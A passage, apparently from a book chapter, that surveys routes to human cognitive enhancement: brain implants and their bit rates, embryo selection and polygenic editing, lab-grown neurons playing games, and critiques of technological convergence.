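In January 2024 Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, became the first person to receive Neuralink's implant. Vance's *The Merge* describes how a surgeon removed a circle of skull and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into the motor cortex. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* reports that only 10 to 15% of the first patient's implant was working, against about 400 of the 1,024 electrodes in the second patient's. Even so, Neuralink's *PRIME Study Progress Update* reports that on his first day the second patient broke the record for moving a cursor with any other company's interface, so performance does not rise in proportion to the number of electrodes.

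Neuralink had 21 trial participants in January 2026, including seven who had surgery in London between October and December 2025, as reported in UCLH BRC's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial*. By November it had more than 30, and it announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved its first pivotal trial, a late-stage trial that can support an application to sell a device. Silverman notes in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the implant is still experimental.

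Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) gives Neuralink's own figures for speed. These are over 10 bits per second with a cursor, compared with 8 to 10 for able-bodied people using a mouse, and 40 words a minute for text, with a target of 140. In 2017, three users of a Stanford system managed between 1.4 and 3.7 bits per second.

Measured cursor speeds depend heavily on the test. Picking the right square on a grid of 1,024 counts as 10 bits, so 10 bits per second means about one correct click a second. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, from April 2026, put an ordinary mouse at about 5 to 6 bits per second and the Brainfingers interface, which needs no surgery, at 0.3 to 0.5. Neuralink's 10 bits per second is higher than that mouse score only because the tests differ.

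Speech interfaces decode attempts to talk instead of attempts to move a hand. A Stanford system reached 62 words a minute in 2023, according to Stanford's Wu Tsai Neuro. The best evidence on durability comes from the University of California, Davis, where a man with ALS independently used a 256-electrode speech implant every day for two years. Constantin (2026), in *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*, reports that the man also works full time. His case shows that a useful connection need not fail within months, though one case can't show how often such implants will last.

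Neuralink's competitors have made different compromises. Synchron threads 16 electrodes through a vein, which avoids opening the skull but keeps them further from the neurons. Precision Neuroscience lays a thin film with 1,024 electrodes on the brain's surface. Paradromics reported that its 421-electrode implant collected more than 200 bits per second with a 56-millisecond delay, measured over ten months. That figure measures the hardware's capacity, and nobody has communicated at close to that speed.

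These interfaces give people abilities they have lost or never had. An average typist manages 51 words a minute and someone speaking comfortably about 160, so the text interfaces are medically impressive but ordinary by the standards of healthy people. Neuralink's cursor figure may slightly exceed the healthy norm on one test, but the test involves pointing at squares, and doing that faster doesn't make a person more intelligent.

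### Ultrasound, injections and living neurons

Wires displace brain tissue, so adding more of them is unlikely to get anyone to 200 million contacts. Ultrasound can reach large areas of the brain without touching its neurons. Merge Labs, co-founded by Sam Altman of OpenAI, announced in January 2026 that it had raised about $250 million to develop interfaces that use molecules instead of electrodes and exchange signals by ultrasound. It presented a research plan but no working device.

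Existing ultrasound methods detect changes in blood flow, which lag neural activity by a second or more. In 2023 Whitney Griggs and colleagues used one to tell which of eight directions a monkey intended to move in. One choice among eight conveys at most three bits, and the slow blood-flow response limits how often an animal can make one. The skull weakens ultrasound, so the researchers worked through an opening in it. Molecules that respond to neurons directly might be faster, but researchers would first have to get them safely into human brain cells.

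Martins and colleagues describe two other methods. Researchers have injected a folded electronic mesh into mouse brains through needles as thin as a tenth of a millimetre. The mesh unfolded and recorded individual neurons for at least eight months, with no sign of lasting immune problems after a year. "Neural dust" would consist of free-floating sensors 10 to 100 micrometres wide, powered and read by ultrasound, but the version tested in rats in 2016 was millimetres long.

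Some electronics have reached the brain through the blood. In late 2025 Deblina Sarkar's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology attached tiny devices to immune cells and injected them into mice. The cells carried the devices to an inflamed part of the brain, where they stimulated nearby neurons when powered by infrared light from outside the body. This is the closest anyone has come to Kurzweil's method of delivery, but the devices could not compute, steer themselves or send data back.

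Biotechnology may offer a better contact than metal. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) describes an interface made of living neurons, for which Neuralink received a US patent on 17 November 2026. Technicians would grow the neurons outside the body and lay them on the cortex, and the neurons would then grow connections into it. A camera or electrodes would read the added cells, and light would control them. The idea is attractive because a neuron can form many synapses without anyone having to place each one, but a patent does not show that the method works in people.

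### Ten bits per second

Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, give a strong reason to doubt that people could use as much bandwidth as they wanted, even if one of these methods supplied it. They measured human behaviour in bits, by how many alternatives a person can choose between in a given time. Each bit halves the number of possibilities.

An expert typist produces 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is predictable enough that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about ten bits a second. How hard the typist hits the keys doesn't count, because it doesn't change the text.

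People take in information slowly even when they barely have to move, so slow fingers don't explain the limit. In blindfold speedcubing, a competitor studies a Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. A cube has about 2^65 arrangements, so memorising one means taking in about 65 bits. One record-holder did this in 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second, with very little movement. Memory champions study shuffled cards at about 18 bits per second and strings of binary digits at about 5. The highest rates in Zheng and Meister's survey were between 28 and 50 bits per second, for reading and recognising objects.

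Each of the six million colour-detecting cells in one eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, or 1.6 billion bits per second altogether. The senses take in around a hundred million times more information than affects behaviour.

By the typist's formula, the text interfaces compare with healthy people as follows:

| | Words per minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| BrainGate handwriting, 2021 | 18 | 1.5 |
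| BrainGate finger typing, 2026 | 22 | 1.8 |
| Neuralink, January 2026 | 40 | 3.3 |
| Average typist | 51 | 4.3 |
| Stanford speech, 2023 | 62 | 5.2 |
| Expert typist | 120 | 10 |
| Neuralink's target | 140 | 11.7 |
| Narrated presentation | 160 | 13.3 |

Elon Musk, who founded Neuralink, has said that fingers are too slow and that the company's purpose is a fast connection that would let people live in symbiosis with AI. Neuralink's target rate, however, is a little slower than speech. Zheng and Meister suggest that Musk use a telephone instead, because they predict that his brain would communicate at about 10 bits per second even over a fast connection.

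Someone dictating at 160 words a minute could finish a 100,000-word book in under ten and a half hours. Authors take months or years because they have to work out what to say, so a brain-computer interface a thousand times faster than dictation would save them about ten hours.

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or catch themselves when they trip, and that including them would give a vastly higher rate. He accepted the figure for conscious tasks. The rate also depends on what is counted. *What Needs to be Known* (2025) cites estimates that speech carries about 39 bits per second measured by its sounds but 13 by its words. Even the higher of these rates would be far too low for a plan that relies on millions or billions of bits.

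A more serious doubt concerns thoughts that never reach behaviour. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, notes that all the measurements come from people acting through ordinary bodies, so a faster inner stream of plans or meanings could exist. Its size is an empirical question. Jiang still expects diminishing returns from better electrodes. They can reduce errors and save effort, but users have to choose what they mean to communicate and confirm it, because a word that becomes active in the brain may be one of several that the speaker is about to reject.

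Angle accepts most of the estimate but denies that it makes high-capacity implants pointless. An interface may have to record a great deal of neural activity to find the few bits that matter, just as a speed camera needs a detailed photograph to read the few characters on a number plate. Angle sells such interfaces, but the argument is sound, and Jiang makes it too. It explains why patients need more electrodes, but it gives no reason to think that more electrodes will make healthy people think faster.

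### Eyes and screens

Bostrom had made a similar objection in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. People do not need a brain implant to reach the internet, because the eye already sends the brain about ten million bits per second. The brain also has a large system, the visual cortex, that evolved to interpret this data. Sending more data would do little to improve thinking unless somebody also improved the parts of the brain that interpret it.

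Reading uses at most about 45 bits per second, and by Bostrom's figure the eye can carry over 200,000 times that. A faster connection to the brain would not help a student who cannot follow a page of mathematics.

Bostrom considered whether the brain could learn to use a new channel, as a baby learns to use its eyes. If it can learn to interpret an arbitrary new signal, he asked, why not simply show it that signal on a screen, which needs no surgery? He also thought that transferring ideas directly would be hard, because each brain develops its own way of representing them, whereas computers share standard formats.

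### More memory, or more processing

The best reply is that an implant might connect beyond the senses, where the brain stores memories or combines ideas, and do some of the work that now limits us. *Multi-Level Perception Systems in Fusion of Lifeforms*, a review from January 2026, describes this type of device as a "brain co-processor". It would record the brain's activity, compute a response and feed it back as stimulation. Bostrom's screen cannot easily do the same, because people must first pay attention to what it shows.

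There is some evidence that computer-guided brain stimulation can improve memory. In 2018 Robert Hampson and colleagues worked with epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus, a region essential for forming new memories. Their model learned how activity in one part of the hippocampus led to activity in the next when a patient remembered something correctly. They then stimulated the second part with the pattern the model predicted. Patients did about a third better on a memory test than without stimulation. Epilepsy often impairs memory, so the stimulation may have restored impaired memory rather than enhanced normal memory. Either way, it changed how the brain processed information without supplying the facts to be remembered.

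An implant that only added storage would probably do little to improve memory. Zheng and Meister calculate that someone who memorised without pause for a hundred years would take in less than 4 gigabytes, while the brain's synapses might hold up to 50,000 gigabytes. If that is roughly right, people forget for reasons other than lack of space. A useful implant would have to improve what the brain keeps, or retrieve it faster and at the right moment.

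Extra processing is more promising because it could raise intelligence without raising the rate of output. A chess player who takes five minutes to choose among 30 legal moves delivers about 5 bits, or less than 0.02 bits per second, whether the player is a beginner or a grandmaster. A posthuman might still speak at 13 bits per second but have much better things to say. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" the limit on conscious thought. Even if he is right, extra processing could still greatly improve minds.

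To reply to the brain, an implant would have to recognise a half-formed thought and return something the rest of the brain could use, which takes far more than bandwidth. Ready-made skills look especially difficult to supply. Jiang argues that a pianist's ability depends on a particular pair of hands and on years of correcting errors, so another person could not use a copy of the pianist's brain activity. He leaves open whether an implant could write facts or concepts directly. An adult brain might learn to work with an artificial region over several years, as users of artificial ears learn to understand speech, but nobody has tested this with reasoning.

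A fair trial would give two groups of healthy volunteers the same software, one through an implant and the other on an ordinary screen, and set them unfamiliar problems. If the implant group did much better after equal practice, Bostrom's objection would fail for that kind of task. But surgery on healthy people would be hard to justify until the operation was very safe. The human trials listed in Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* are for people with paralysis, severe speech impairment or severe loss of vision.

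## Changing the brain through genes and grown tissue

Changing a person's genes might improve the brain itself, whereas a faster connection helps little if the brain cannot use it. Thousands of genetic variants influence intelligence, nearly all of them very slightly, and everyone carries a mixture of helpful and unhelpful ones. A child born with a better mixture could be more intelligent without an implant.

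### The best of ten embryos

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) usually produces several embryos, and doctors transfer one or two to the womb. A laboratory can take a few cells from each embryo, read the DNA and compute a polygenic score, which predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. Parents can then choose the embryo with the highest score for intelligence. This doesn't alter any embryo's DNA, so the parents are choosing among children they might have had anyway.

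The average gain over choosing an embryo at random is the product of three numbers:

gain = *E*(*n*) × *s* × *r*

Here *E*(*n*) is the expected highest value among *n* random draws from a bell curve, in standard deviations, *s* is the spread of the embryos' genetic potential for IQ, and *r* is the correlation between the score and the true genetic differences among the embryos.

IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points. If genes account for half the variance in IQ, and half of that genetic variance lies between siblings because each inherits a random half of each parent's genes, then *s* is 15 × √(½ × ½), or 7.5 points. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom used this value in a 2014 paper on embryo selection, which the blog post *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) summarises. For ten embryos, *E*(*n*) is 1.54, so selecting with a perfect score would add about 11.5 points, and selecting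 with a score that has a correlation of 0.4 would add 4.6.

| Embryos | *E*(*n*) | Gain with a perfect score | Gain with a correlation of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 8.7 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 | 7.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 24.3 | 9.7 |

Selecting from a thousand embryos gives only about twice the gain of selecting from ten, because each extra embryo is less likely to beat the best one so far. A better score helps much more, since the gain rises in proportion to *r*.

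### What happens with real scores

In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019), Karavani, Zuk and colleagues simulated selecting embryos for IQ. They randomly paired the genomes of young Greek men as if each pair were a couple, then shuffled the DNA as reproduction would to create simulated embryos. The best genetic score then available explained 4.3% of the variation in the men's IQs. Choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos gained about 3 IQ points, while choosing from five, a typical number from one IVF cycle, gained about 2.5.

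Individual results would vary a lot. Karavani and colleagues also considered a couple of average intelligence choosing among ten embryos using a much better genetic score, one that explained 15% of the differences in intelligence. The chosen child would have an expected IQ of 106, but the 95% range would run from 88 to 125, with about a one in four chance of an IQ below 100. They also checked height in 28 large families whose children had grown up, and the child with the top score for height was usually not the tallest.

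Some embryos are also lost because they have abnormal chromosomes, do not survive freezing or do not implant. Gwern Branwen's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* accounted for these losses and found that the polygenic scores available in 2016 would gain real IVF patients only 0.4 to 0.7 IQ points. Branwen put the maximum gain from ten embryos at 9 points, assuming no losses and a perfect reading of common variants. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* puts this maximum at 6.

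The maximum gain from embryo selection depends on how well a polygenic score can tell siblings apart, which is harder than telling strangers apart. Researchers build a score by comparing the DNA and test results of hundreds of thousands of mostly unrelated people. Some of the patterns they find do not come from a variant's effect on the person who carries it. Parents with a variant that makes them bookish may keep more books at home, and their children may do better partly because of the books. Test results may also differ between people of different ancestry because they went to different schools. Embryos from one couple would share the same home and ancestry, so this part of the score cannot distinguish between them. In USC Dornsife's *Embryo selection aimed at ensuring health, intelligence of children scrutinized*, the economist Patrick Turley calls polygenic scores weak predictors of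 most adult outcomes, even before this loss of accuracy.

Scores are also less accurate when applied to a different population, as when a couple from Nigeria uses a score built mainly on Europeans. Most of the variants in a score are markers that people tend to inherit along with nearby variants that affect the trait. Which markers go with which variants differs with ancestry. *Polygenic risk scores and embryonic screening* raises this problem for regulators.

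Even so, Ishii (2026) notes in *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection* that companies already offer to help parents find embryos they consider "intelligent", and argues that policymakers should consider a ban. In 2024 The Guardian reported that one American company, Heliospect Genomics, was telling prospective customers to expect a gain of more than six IQ points from choosing among ten embryos. By the formula, that requires an *r* of at least 0.52, or a score that explains about 14% of the differences in IQ, three times as much as the score Karavani and colleagues used. Better data might have made such a score possible, but a buyer would need to know whether the company measured its accuracy between siblings.

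Nobody can yet check such promises against the children, because the first birth after polygenic screening was in 2020. *Foretelling the Future*, a 2025 review, notes that most of the evidence comes from models. Parents may also forgo some of the possible gain. In the interview *How Much Can Embryo Selection Increase IQ?*, Jonathan Anomaly, who works for the embryo-testing company Herasight, discusses why most parents do not simply choose the embryo with the highest predicted IQ.

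Law also limits the market. Progress Educational Trust's *Genetic screening of embryos may not lead to smarter babies* reports that when Karavani's paper came out, the UK allowed embryo screening only to prevent serious inherited disease, while some other countries had no specific rules. *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*, a 2026 review, reports that professional societies consider polygenic screening not ready for clinical use.

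A few extra IQ points from embryo selection could matter to a child, and more so to a country if many parents used it, but they would not take anyone past the best living human minds. Shulman and Bostrom expected selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years.

### Breeding in the laboratory

Shulman and Bostrom expected much more from repeating the process without waiting for anyone to grow up. MIRI's *New Paper* (2013), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says the institute first described this "iterated embryo selection" in 2009. The cycle runs as follows:

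1. Read the DNA of a batch of embryos and keep those with the best scores.
2. Take stem cells from them and turn these into eggs and sperm, which Shulman and Bostrom thought might take six months or less.
3. Combine the new eggs and sperm to make more embryos.
4. Repeat until the changes are large enough, then implant the final embryos.

If each round gained 4.6 points, ten rounds would add 46 points in about five years. Breeding people in the ordinary way would take about 250 years. Starting from average donors, the result would be an IQ of 146, which about one person in 900 already reaches. On a bell curve, the highest IQ among eight billion people would be around 195. Passing that would take 21 rounds, or a little over ten years.

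That arithmetic assumes the gain stays constant, which it almost certainly would not, because selection uses up the variation it works on. The markers in the score also become less correlated with the variants that affect intelligence as DNA is reshuffled in each generation, so somebody would have to keep rebuilding the score. Nobody has studied a sizeable group of people with an IQ of 195, and no test could measure them properly. The estimate relies on small effects continuing to add up far beyond the observed range.

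Breeding from a few donors would expose the effects of harmful recessive variants, so the programme would need many donors or would have to use some of its selection to remove those variants. The children would then be only distantly related to the people raising them. Branwen guessed that a first batch might cost between $1 million and $100 million.

The biggest technical obstacle to iterated embryo selection is making human eggs and sperm from stem cells. In mice, Katsuhiko Hayashi and his colleagues in Japan made eggs from reprogrammed skin cells in 2016, and some grew into healthy pups. Human cells have been much harder. In 2025 a team at Oregon Health & Science University made human eggs another way, by moving the nuclei of skin cells into donated eggs. About 9% of the fertilised eggs developed for about six days, but they had abnormal chromosomes. EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection*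 quotes a median forecast of 2033 for the first birth from eggs or sperm made from stem cells. Iterated selection would require many such steps to work reliably in a row.

### Editing many variants at once

Selection can only use variants that the parents or donors carry, whereas editing can introduce others. The usual tool is CRISPR, in which a short piece of RNA guides an enzyme to a chosen place in the genome, where the enzyme cuts or alters the DNA.

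Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues (2025) modeled the effects of editing embryos at up to ten places in the genome per disease in *Heritable polygenic editing*, published in *Nature*. In their model, lifetime risk fell from 10% to 0.2% for type 2 diabetes and from 1% to 0.1% for schizophrenia. Editing only five places would lower LDL cholesterol by about five standard deviations. They thought editing tens or hundreds of variants might become technically possible within about 30 years.

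The largest effects came from rare protective variants that most people lack. Depression has fewer of these, and ten edits reduced its risk only from 15% to 9%. Visscher and colleagues did not model intelligence, though they thought editing might one day change it greatly. Intelligence probably resembles depression more than cholesterol. The researchers put the typical effect of one variant on a complex trait at less than about 1% of a standard deviation, or 0.15 IQ points. Replacing both of an embryo's copies would add at most 0.3 points. A 15-point gain would take at least 50 edits if both copies were unhelpful at every site, and about 100 if only one was.

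Visscher and colleagues are frank about what could go wrong:

- Researchers have identified few of the variants that actually cause common diseases. If the two most important of the ten for heart disease turned out to be mere markers, the predicted reduction in risk would shrink from about 32-fold to under 10-fold.
- Most variants affect several traits. One that protects against a disease may cause another, or may do something useful at an earlier stage of life.
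- CRISPR sometimes alters the wrong place. If each edit had a 1% chance of doing so, a hundred edits would have a 63% chance of at least one mistake.
- The model adds up effects measured in ordinary people. Very unusual combinations might interact in ways nobody has seen, and some might kill the embryo.

In a commentary that *Nature* published with the analysis, Shai Carmi, Henry Greely and Kevin Mitchell called such editing unsafe and unproven. Carmi had also helped to lead the work by Karavani and colleagues. The critics are right about current technology, and Visscher and colleagues do not dispute that, but they think such editing is close enough to need rules.

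One rule they suggest would limit editing to combinations of protective variants that living people already have. They estimate that about one person in two billion carries all ten of a set of variants that protect against Alzheimer's disease, so somebody alive may well have that combination. The rule is a sensible precaution, but if regulators applied it to intelligence, they would rule out posthumans in Bostrom's sense, because nobody could be given a genetic advantage that no living person has.

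The Chinese scientist He Jiankui arranged the only known births from edited embryos so far. In 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited in an attempt to make them immune to HIV, and he went to prison for it. In a 2020 survey, Françoise Baylis and her colleagues counted about 70 countries that prohibited heritable editing and found none that expressly allowed it. Since 2015, the US Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for trials of such editing.

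### Pearce's biointelligence explosion

The philosopher David Pearce (2012), in *The Biointelligence Explosion*, described genetic improvement as a feedback loop. People would rewrite their own genetic code with the help of narrow AI, software that is good at particular tasks such as predicting what an edit will do. The improved people would then be better at designing the next improvements. Pearce prefers this to AI alone partly because he thinks digital computers are not conscious.

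Generation time is the obvious difficulty if the edits are made in embryos. Suppose that designing and testing a set of edits takes five years and that the resulting child needs 25 years to become a useful scientist. If each generation designed and tested edits twice as fast as the last, the first four cycles would take 30, 27.5, 26.25 and about 25.6 years, or about 109 years in total, compared with 120 without any speedup. An intelligence explosion would require the whole cycle to shrink. If 30-year cycles could halve every time, any number of them would fit into 60 years, but better laboratory work could not shorten childhood that much.

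Pearce expected gains through children to take "hundreds and perhaps thousands of years", and put his hopes in adults who edit their own genes. These "biohackers" would begin with single genes, move on to hundreds, grow new neurons and even enlarge their skulls to make room. Software would let them do this without understanding every letter of the genetic code, much as most people use a computer without reading machine code.

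Editing a living person's genes has become more realistic since he wrote. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, with an editing drug that researchers had designed in about six months to correct a single harmful mutation. The drug worked in his liver, which takes up such drugs easily, but Visscher and colleagues list the brain among the tissues that are hard to reach. Many of the variants that affect intelligence also probably act while the brain is forming, so editing them in an adult may come too late.

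Pearce's own example shows why progress would be slow. The neuroscientist Joe Tsien gave mice extra copies of a gene for part of a receptor involved in memory. The mice learned better but were also more sensitive to pain. Pearce imagines a person with the same edit adding a variant of another gene to dull the pain. Each correction may have side effects of its own. A hundred edits make 4,950 pairs that might interact, and groups of three might interact too.

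He expected people to try out edits in simulation first. That requires a model that can predict how a changed gene will affect a particular brain, and researchers still cannot emulate a worm with 300 neurons. If they tested edits on people instead, they would need about 39,000 edited and 39,000 unedited people to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.3 IQ points. A bundle of edits might produce a gain large enough to notice, but researchers would not know which edits had helped.

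Pearce conceded that proper trials in long-lived humans would take decades and that ethics committees would reject most proposals, but he expected people to experiment on themselves anyway. Some surely would. An edit that acted as quickly as a drug could show its benefits within months, while cancer or early dementia might not appear for 30 years. Repeated rounds of editing in adults can therefore be fast only if people are willing to start each round before they know the long-term effects of the last.

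### Neurons in a dish

Biotechnology can also grow brain cells outside a brain. Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022) reported in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* that neurons growing on a chip had learned to play Pong, the 1970s video game in which a paddle has to meet a moving ball. Several of the researchers worked for Cortical Labs, a company in Melbourne.

They grew human neurons from stem cells and took others from mouse embryos. Each culture had something like a million cells, sitting on electrodes that could both stimulate them and record from them. The game worked like this:

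1. Eight electrodes told the cells where the ball was. Which electrode fired gave its height, and the rate of the pulses, from 4 to 40 a second, gave its distance.
2. The computer compared the activity in areas that it treated as "up" and "down", and moved the paddle accordingly.
3. After a hit, every one of the eight electrodes fired together in a brief, regular burst.
4. After a miss, the cells received four seconds of random pulses.

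The feedback was based on the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle, according to which a nervous system acts to make its surroundings more predictable. If this is right, the cells should change their activity to avoid the random pulses, which they could do only by hitting the ball.

In 20-minute sessions, both human and mouse cultures had longer rallies after the first five minutes than during them. Chips without cells, a paddle driven by random noise, and cultures that received no information about the ball did not improve. In a second set of 486 sessions, the researchers varied the feedback. Cultures improved only when they got the regular burst for a hit and the random pulses for a miss. Information about the ball's position was not enough by itself.

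This is good evidence that the cultures learned, but they learned very little. A later paper gives an average of 69 rallies per session, so the cultures missed about every 17 seconds, with the random pulses and a pause taking up about eight of those seconds. Cultures that played on three successive days did not get significantly better from one day to the next. The word "sentience" in the title is also too strong, because Kagan and colleagues defined it as responding to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes, which does not require any subjective experience.

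The later paper, *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2025), compared the cultures with three standard AI algorithms that learn by trial and error. Each algorithm got 70 rallies, about as many as a culture plays in a session. The cultures had longer rallies and improved more, even when the algorithms received equally simple information about the ball. When allowed tens of thousands of rallies, all three algorithms overtook the cultures.

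The cells therefore learn more from each attempt, at least at first. A computer can make up for that by practising faster than real time, whereas the cultures would need four days of continuous play to get through 20,000 rallies. The computer can then copy what it has learned to any number of machines. Pong can also be played without learning, since one line of code can keep the paddle level with the ball.

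Cortical Labs began selling a computer based on this work, the CL1, in March 2025, according to RocaNews' *Brain Cells Play Doom* (2026). By May 2026 the company also had units in server racks that researchers could use over the internet, according to Arab News' *Australian researchers teach brain cells to play ‘Doom’*. Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom* says each unit can hold about 800,000 neurons and keep them alive for up to six months.

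In February 2026 the company showed 200,000 human neurons playing Doom, a 1993 game in which the player explores corridors and shoots monsters. An independent programmer, Sean Cole, had connected them to the game in about a week. Popular Science's *Computer run on human brain cells learned to play ‘Doom’* reports that the neurons did better than a player shooting at random but often lost.

It is unclear how much of the playing the neurons did. One ordinary program turned the game into pulses, and a second, which learned as it went, turned the cells' responses into moves. Buntz (2026), in *The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence*, found a warning in Cole's notes that the second program tended to take over the decisions. Scientific American reports that the neurons and the algorithm together beat the algorithm alone. That is encouraging, but a fair comparison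 would replace the living cells with recorded or scrambled signals and let the software train just as long. Cole built ways to run this kind of test into the system.

A fruit fly's brain has fewer neurons than the Doom culture, but a fly can navigate, court a mate and remember a smell. The culture has enough cells to do the same but lacks the arrangement that a fly's neurons acquire during development, and adding more cells would not supply it. Oxygen can soak through only a few tenths of a millimetre of tissue, so thicker tissue needs blood vessels. Organoids, small balls of brain tissue grown from stem cells, soon reach that limit.

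Advocates of these machines emphasize energy efficiency. Feng Guo of Indiana University, whose group has used an organoid for simple speech recognition, told Scientific American that silicon would need at least a million times the power of a brain to match it. But that comparison is with a whole brain, and nobody has grown a culture that can do anything close to what a brain does. The pumps, heaters and electronics that keep a culture alive also use power.

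Researchers could also transplant lab-grown cells into a brain. In 2013 Steven Goldman, Maiken Nedergaard and their colleagues at the University of Rochester put human glial cells, which support neurons, into the brains of newborn mice. The mice learned faster as adults. In 2022 Sergiu Pașca's group at Stanford transplanted human organoids into newborn rats, and some of the human neurons responded when the researchers moved the rats' whiskers. A brain can evidently use cells it did not grow if it receives them early enough. But the mice received glia larger and more complex than their own. To benefit in the same way, people would need cells better than human ones, and making those would require knowing which genes to change.

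## Whether combining technologies produces general intelligence

The culture of neurons that played Doom had more cells than a fly's brain but lacked the arrangement that gives a fly its abilities. Critics of convergence see a similar problem with the whole programme. Nanotechnology supplies materials and instruments, biotechnology supplies cells and ways to alter them, and information technology supplies storage and computing power. A generally intelligent system also needs an organisation that lets its parts learn and solve problems together. Combining these technologies does not provide a description of that organisation, because none of the three includes one.

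This objection implies that the organisation must have a source, but the source could be a theory, an existing brain or trial and error. Evolution produced human brains without a theory. Information technology includes AI, so a successful AI program would mean that one of the three fields had supplied the organisation, but AI would have supplied this essential part without nanotechnology or biotechnology.

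In a jingle from the 2002 NBIC report, cognitive scientists think of something, nanotechnologists build it, biologists implement it, and computer specialists monitor and control it. Under this division of labour, cognitive scientists would have to work out how to produce general intelligence. At the time, they could explain a good deal about particular abilities, such as colour vision, but had no account of general intelligence that an engineer could build from.

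### What a cubic centimetre of memory leaves out

The lifetime of video Robinett describes would take up 375,000 terabytes and fit into a cubic centimetre of nanoscale memory. That is about a hundred million times what Zheng and Meister think a person could memorise in a hundred years of constant effort. The recording would still not be more intelligent than its owner, so storing more information is not enough to produce greater intelligence.

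Suppose the owner of a 95-year recording wants the name of a man she met at a wedding 30 years ago. A machine would need 50 minutes to play the whole recording at a million times normal speed. An index would be much faster, but somebody has to decide what goes into it. Dates are easy to index, and software can recognise faces. Indexing every time she was too proud to apologise is harder, because that depends on what she was thinking and what an apology would have meant to the other person.

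Which parts of a recording are relevant also depends on the question. A doctor and a lawyer might want different minutes of the same afternoon, so no single ranking would suit both. To work out why a friend stopped calling, the recording's owner might have to infer something that happened when she was not there, which more storage would not have captured.

A few people have had memories close to what Robinett's device would provide. The Russian psychologist Alexander Luria spent decades studying Solomon Shereshevsky, who could recall long tables of numbers years after seeing them. Luria once gave him a table in which the rows ran 1234, 2345, 3456 and so on. Shereshevsky memorised it digit by digit and did not notice the pattern. He also had trouble following ordinary prose, because each word called up a vivid image that interfered with the meaning. One man's case can't settle how memory and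 intelligence are related, but it shows that an enormous memory can exist without much gain in understanding.

Memory alone cannot replace organisation in a physical machine. In principle, a machine could store a suitable reply to every possible conversation and look up the right one, but the list would be too large to build. English carries about one bit per character, so there are roughly 2^1000, or 10^301, sensible conversations 1,000 characters long, while the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. Nordmann cites the logician Alasdair Urquhart on this difference between a machine that exists mathematically and one that somebody could build. A physical system needs organisation to produce its replies from something far smaller than a list of them.

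### Lanier on hardware and software

In *One Half a Manifesto* (2000), the computer scientist Jaron Lanier accepted that computers would keep getting faster. Doubling every year and a half gives 20 doublings in 30 years, or a millionfold gain. But he argued that somebody would still have to write the program that began the progress towards superhuman intelligence, and that people had given "absolutely no evidence of being able to write such software". He thought his colleagues were hoping that fast enough computers would somehow write it themselves.

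Lanier's experience with his own laptop gave him reason for doubt. In about 1990, a program took an hour to index his files for searching. Ten years later, the same job ran overnight on a much faster machine. Part of the reason was that a problem twice as large usually takes much more than twice as long to solve. If the work grows with the square of the problem's size, a computer a million times faster can handle a problem a thousand times as large. If it grows with the cube, the computer can handle a problem a hundred times as large. If every added item doubles the work, the computer can handle only 20 more items.

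Another reason was that parts improve at different rates. The capacity of Lanier's disk had grown faster than the speed at which the computer could read it. He also complained that software is brittle, since one wrong character can stop a program, and that large programs accumulate old code that later programmers are afraid to remove. Edge's *The Central Metaphor of Everything?* made a slightly different distinction, between things with simple connections to their surroundings and things with complicated ones. A memory chip, which has to do little besides store a bit and return it, is a much better candidate for Moore's law than a program that has to interact with people and other programs.

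Lanier expected biotechnology to have the same problems. Firms and laboratories were building valuable databases and models, but these didn't work together, and he thought researchers would keep transferring data between them by hand. If he was right, the fields could supply each other with tools for years without producing a unified body of knowledge about the brain, let alone a mind.

A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units that learns by adjusting the connections. Some of Lanier's colleagues imagined one that would grow with Moore's law until it had a moment of insight and rewrote its own operating system. Lanier objected that, in every example he knew, a part of a system that could change fast could not change very much. Germs soon become resistant to a new drug, but they would take a very long time to evolve into owls.

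### Shared atoms and missing theories

In *Living with Uncertainty* (2005), the philosophers Jean-Pierre Dupuy and Alexei Grinbaum criticised the programme on different grounds. They argued that the NBIC fields are united by shared assumptions rather than by the ability to handle atoms, since chemists have been rearranging atoms for at least two centuries. They identified these assumptions as what the philosopher Karl Popper called a metaphysical research programme, a set of beliefs about the world that guide research but that no experiment can test. The main assumption is that nature and life are artefacts of a kind, so engineers can take over the work of evolution. Dupuy and Grinbaum's example is the futurist Damien Broderick, who described early life as "genetic algorithms in planetary numbers", borrowing the name of a type of computer program.

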